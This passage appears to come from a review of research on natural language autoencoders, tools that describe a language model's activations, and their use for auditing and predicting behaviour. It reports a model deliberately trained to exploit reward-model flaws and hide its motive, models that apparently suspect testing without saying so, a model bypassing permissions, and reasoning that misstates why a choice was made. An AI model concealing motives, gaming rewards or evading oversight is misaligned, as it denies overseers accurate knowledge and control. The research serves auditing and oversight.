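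| Completion | Added text | Expected effect of suppressing the state |
|---|---|---|
| True | The model is deciding to soften bad news | It gives bad news more bluntly |
| Missing | None | No prediction |
| False | The model is estimating the reader's social class | It adapts less to the reader's class |

If the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" are enough to identify the activation, deleting the true completion does not lower the score. If the completion does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on whether it moves the estimate closer to the original activation, so a false completion that moves it equally close scores just as well. Suppressing the state would distinguish between a true completion, a false one and none at all, but the training never does this.

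The score does penalise some false completions. The reconstructor is a language model, so mentioning social class may move its estimate towards activations for texts about class, which would increase the error. But the objection holds for claims about what the model does with an activation, because that depends on the layers above it. If researchers randomised all those layers, as in the tests of heat maps, the model's output would become nonsense, and a correct description of how the original model used the activation would become false. The score would stay the same, because neither the activation nor its description would have changed.

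Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information about the activation. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, each an arrow of length 1 pointing right, left, up or down. Suppose the reconstructor has no text and guesses "right". Its squared error is 0 if the arrow points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, so the average is 2. If the text correctly states that the arrow is horizontal, only right and left remain, and the average error of the same guess is still (0 + 4)/2 = 2. No other guess of length 1 does better, so the verbaliser gets no reward for ruling out half the possibilities.

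Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative, has the reconstructor use the text to clean up a noisy copy of the activation. Knowing that the arrow is horizontal is then useful, because the noisy copy helps to show which way it points. On three models, this kept most of the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims. Šekrst and Geld's objection still applies, because Flow-NLA also rewards text for predicting the activation.

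*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim in a description by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. This test is stricter than scoring the whole description by reconstruction, but it deliberately leaves out how the model later uses the activation.

### What the steering experiments show

The experiments with edited descriptions are the best reply to this objection because they measure the model's behaviour instead of the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits show a causal link between the altered state and the output, but point out that the added difference may have worked like a new instruction. A model that receives a signal meaning "even numbers are penalised" might choose odd numbers regardless of what its original activation represented.

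The experiment with rewards has a serious weakness, because its control was a random change that carried no message about rewards. A more informative control would add the same difference to a prompt that never mentioned a reward. If the model changed its behaviour there too, that would show that the reconstructor can write useful instructions, but not that the original description was true. It would also be better to remove the supposed belief from the activation without adding its opposite.

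Šekrst and Geld propose separating the two kinds of claim so that readers can see which part of a description the reconstruction score supports. They also suggest testing a sample of the claims about what states do, and reporting the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for claims that can't be checked. One of their suggested tests, editing a claim and steering the model with the difference, is open to the same objection they raise against the reward experiment.

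### Finding a hidden motive

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of a model's internal state helped an AI auditor find a motive that researchers had deliberately given the model. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the models that score answers during training. It had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed the reason for them. The auditor, which had no access to the training data that created the motive, found it 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

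Some descriptions correctly named the motive, which is evidence that they do more than identify a state. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so the motive in its descriptions may have come from that model's training instead of the activation. This difference may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned. Even with the method, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time.

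Most real audits have no known answer to check the descriptions against. For example, Anthropic uses the method to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. The descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding test, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Making tests more realistic tended to reduce these signs, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing changed them in the expected direction.

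Šekrst and Geld reply that these results show only that some state differs between tests and normal use. It could represent the artificial style of the prompts instead of a belief about being tested. Independent checks are hardest to find for claims about hidden beliefs and deception, the claims auditors most want to check.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to create more tests with known answers, using autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one, they asked the model to judge writers' native languages and ages, and when a book was written. It usually did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text, so the descriptions contained information that the model had but could not easily report. All the scores rose early in training, but some later fell even though reconstruction kept improving.

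Another test measured whether a description could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early, and none of the attempted changes to the method helped. The paper suggests that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

### Testing whether the tools help predict behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a much wider range of behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates it by editing the prompt. It works in four steps:

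1. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts.
2. An AI investigator reads them and picks out behaviour that seems unexpected.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects new responses to see how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Another AI judges how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One model had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the programme's popularity. The title was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

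The researchers use only the measured effects of the edits, not the investigator's explanations, because an AI wrote the explanations and many are probably incomplete. Each test question describes an edit and claims that it would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out cases in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from ideas the investigator chose to test.

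An AI predictor then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of three tools to read the model's activations: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature, or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The predictors could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment they had to predict.

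The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about the model Gemma 3 27B. Each score is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
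| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation alone, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The overall result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target. Letting Opus make more tool calls or read more positions did not help, and neither did an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better instructions and settings.

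### Why the tools did not help

The tools influenced the predictors, but the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out. When the natural language autoencoder changed Opus's answer, it usually shifted it towards "this edit will have no effect". Opus's accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in its instructions only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the descriptions of Gemma's activations repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that the default did not matter. Without these descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

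The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one had caused the other. The descriptions that the predictor read stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the description at every position in the conversation raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

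This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and explaining what it does. It does not prove that the training objective is the cause, since the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle did not help either. Activations may lack the information, or the tools may fail to extract it.

The result is also compatible with the successful audit. The audited model's hidden motive was a specific idea that did not appear in the prompts, so it stood out in the descriptions. In ordinary conversations, the cause is usually already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which of many details mattered. A description that mentions several of them may not help.

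Karvonen and colleagues warn that their test differs from how Anthropic uses these tools in its published assessments of new models. Their test mostly covered fairly simple behaviour, such as a coding mistake, and anyone with access to the model could have run the edit. Anthropic's assessments cover more sophisticated behaviour and often describe what a model believed, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". A claim like this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the restriction without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them by intervening on the model. They also say that most such case studies do not show how much a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.

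The results made Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, less confident in the tools. But in a comment on the forum version of the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, he argues that the study did not test the best case for them. He expects them to be most useful when researchers cannot learn enough from a model's outputs. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone because it suspects it is being tested, and it is very hard to build a realistic test with an opportunity for such harm. This is a fair limit on the result, but the tools still lack a successful trial in the cases where people most need to rely on them.

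### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and trained it to answer whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000.

Both models improved on new conversations, including some from a different source, and came close to Opus 4.8's performance. They also got better at recognising when a planted hint had changed their answers, although the training had not covered this. In one test, users gave their opinion on whether someone had behaved badly, and the researchers asked the model whether that opinion had changed its verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its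 verdict and 9% where it had not. The larger model went from never recognising the influence to recognising it in 11% of cases.

The models did not seem to rely on special access to their own workings. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, but on different tasks.

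Training models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weaker AI observers predict the model's behaviour but misled stronger ones, which already did well from the conversation alone. The explanations often contained specific, confident, but wrong predictions about edits.

### Usefulness as a standard

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability by what it enables people to do. They call a finding *actionable* if it guides a decision with a purpose outside interpretability research, such as fixing training data. A finding is more actionable if it leads to a precisely specified action and there is evidence that the action works. They do not expect every study to meet the standard, and accept that exploratory research may become useful later.

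The Russian replies are a good example of an actionable finding. The descriptions led researchers to look for a particular fault in the training data, and they found it without first having to show that the model believed its users were Russian. If the descriptions had been misleading, the researchers would probably have found nothing and lost some time.

Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simpler alternatives, and the example looks less impressive in such a comparison. Karvonen and colleagues described the language switching to two older Claude models without mentioning its cause, and asked each for its five best hypotheses. Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data in its first three hypotheses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. Anthropic's researchers might therefore have thought of the training data without reading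 any activations. The comparison may favour guessing, because people who already knew the cause wrote the description of the behaviour. A list of guesses also gives researchers less reason to pursue any one of them than a description that keeps mentioning the same language.

Usefulness is a less reliable standard when nobody can check the result of acting on a description. Suppose an auditor approves a model because none of the descriptions mention deception. The descriptions guided a decision, but if they missed the deception, the auditor may not find out until the model has done harm. Orgad and colleagues partly allow for this by asking researchers to test an explanation's faithfulness when it guides changes to a model's output. Researchers would intervene on the parts the explanation identifies and check for the predicted effects.

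For policy, however, they judge a method by whether it makes oversight more feasible, for example by reducing the cost of monitoring. Fluent but false reassurance could also reduce that cost. In the Russian case, the researchers could rely on the training data they found, so the description did not have to be true. An auditor who approves a model based on descriptions of its internal state has no such independent evidence.
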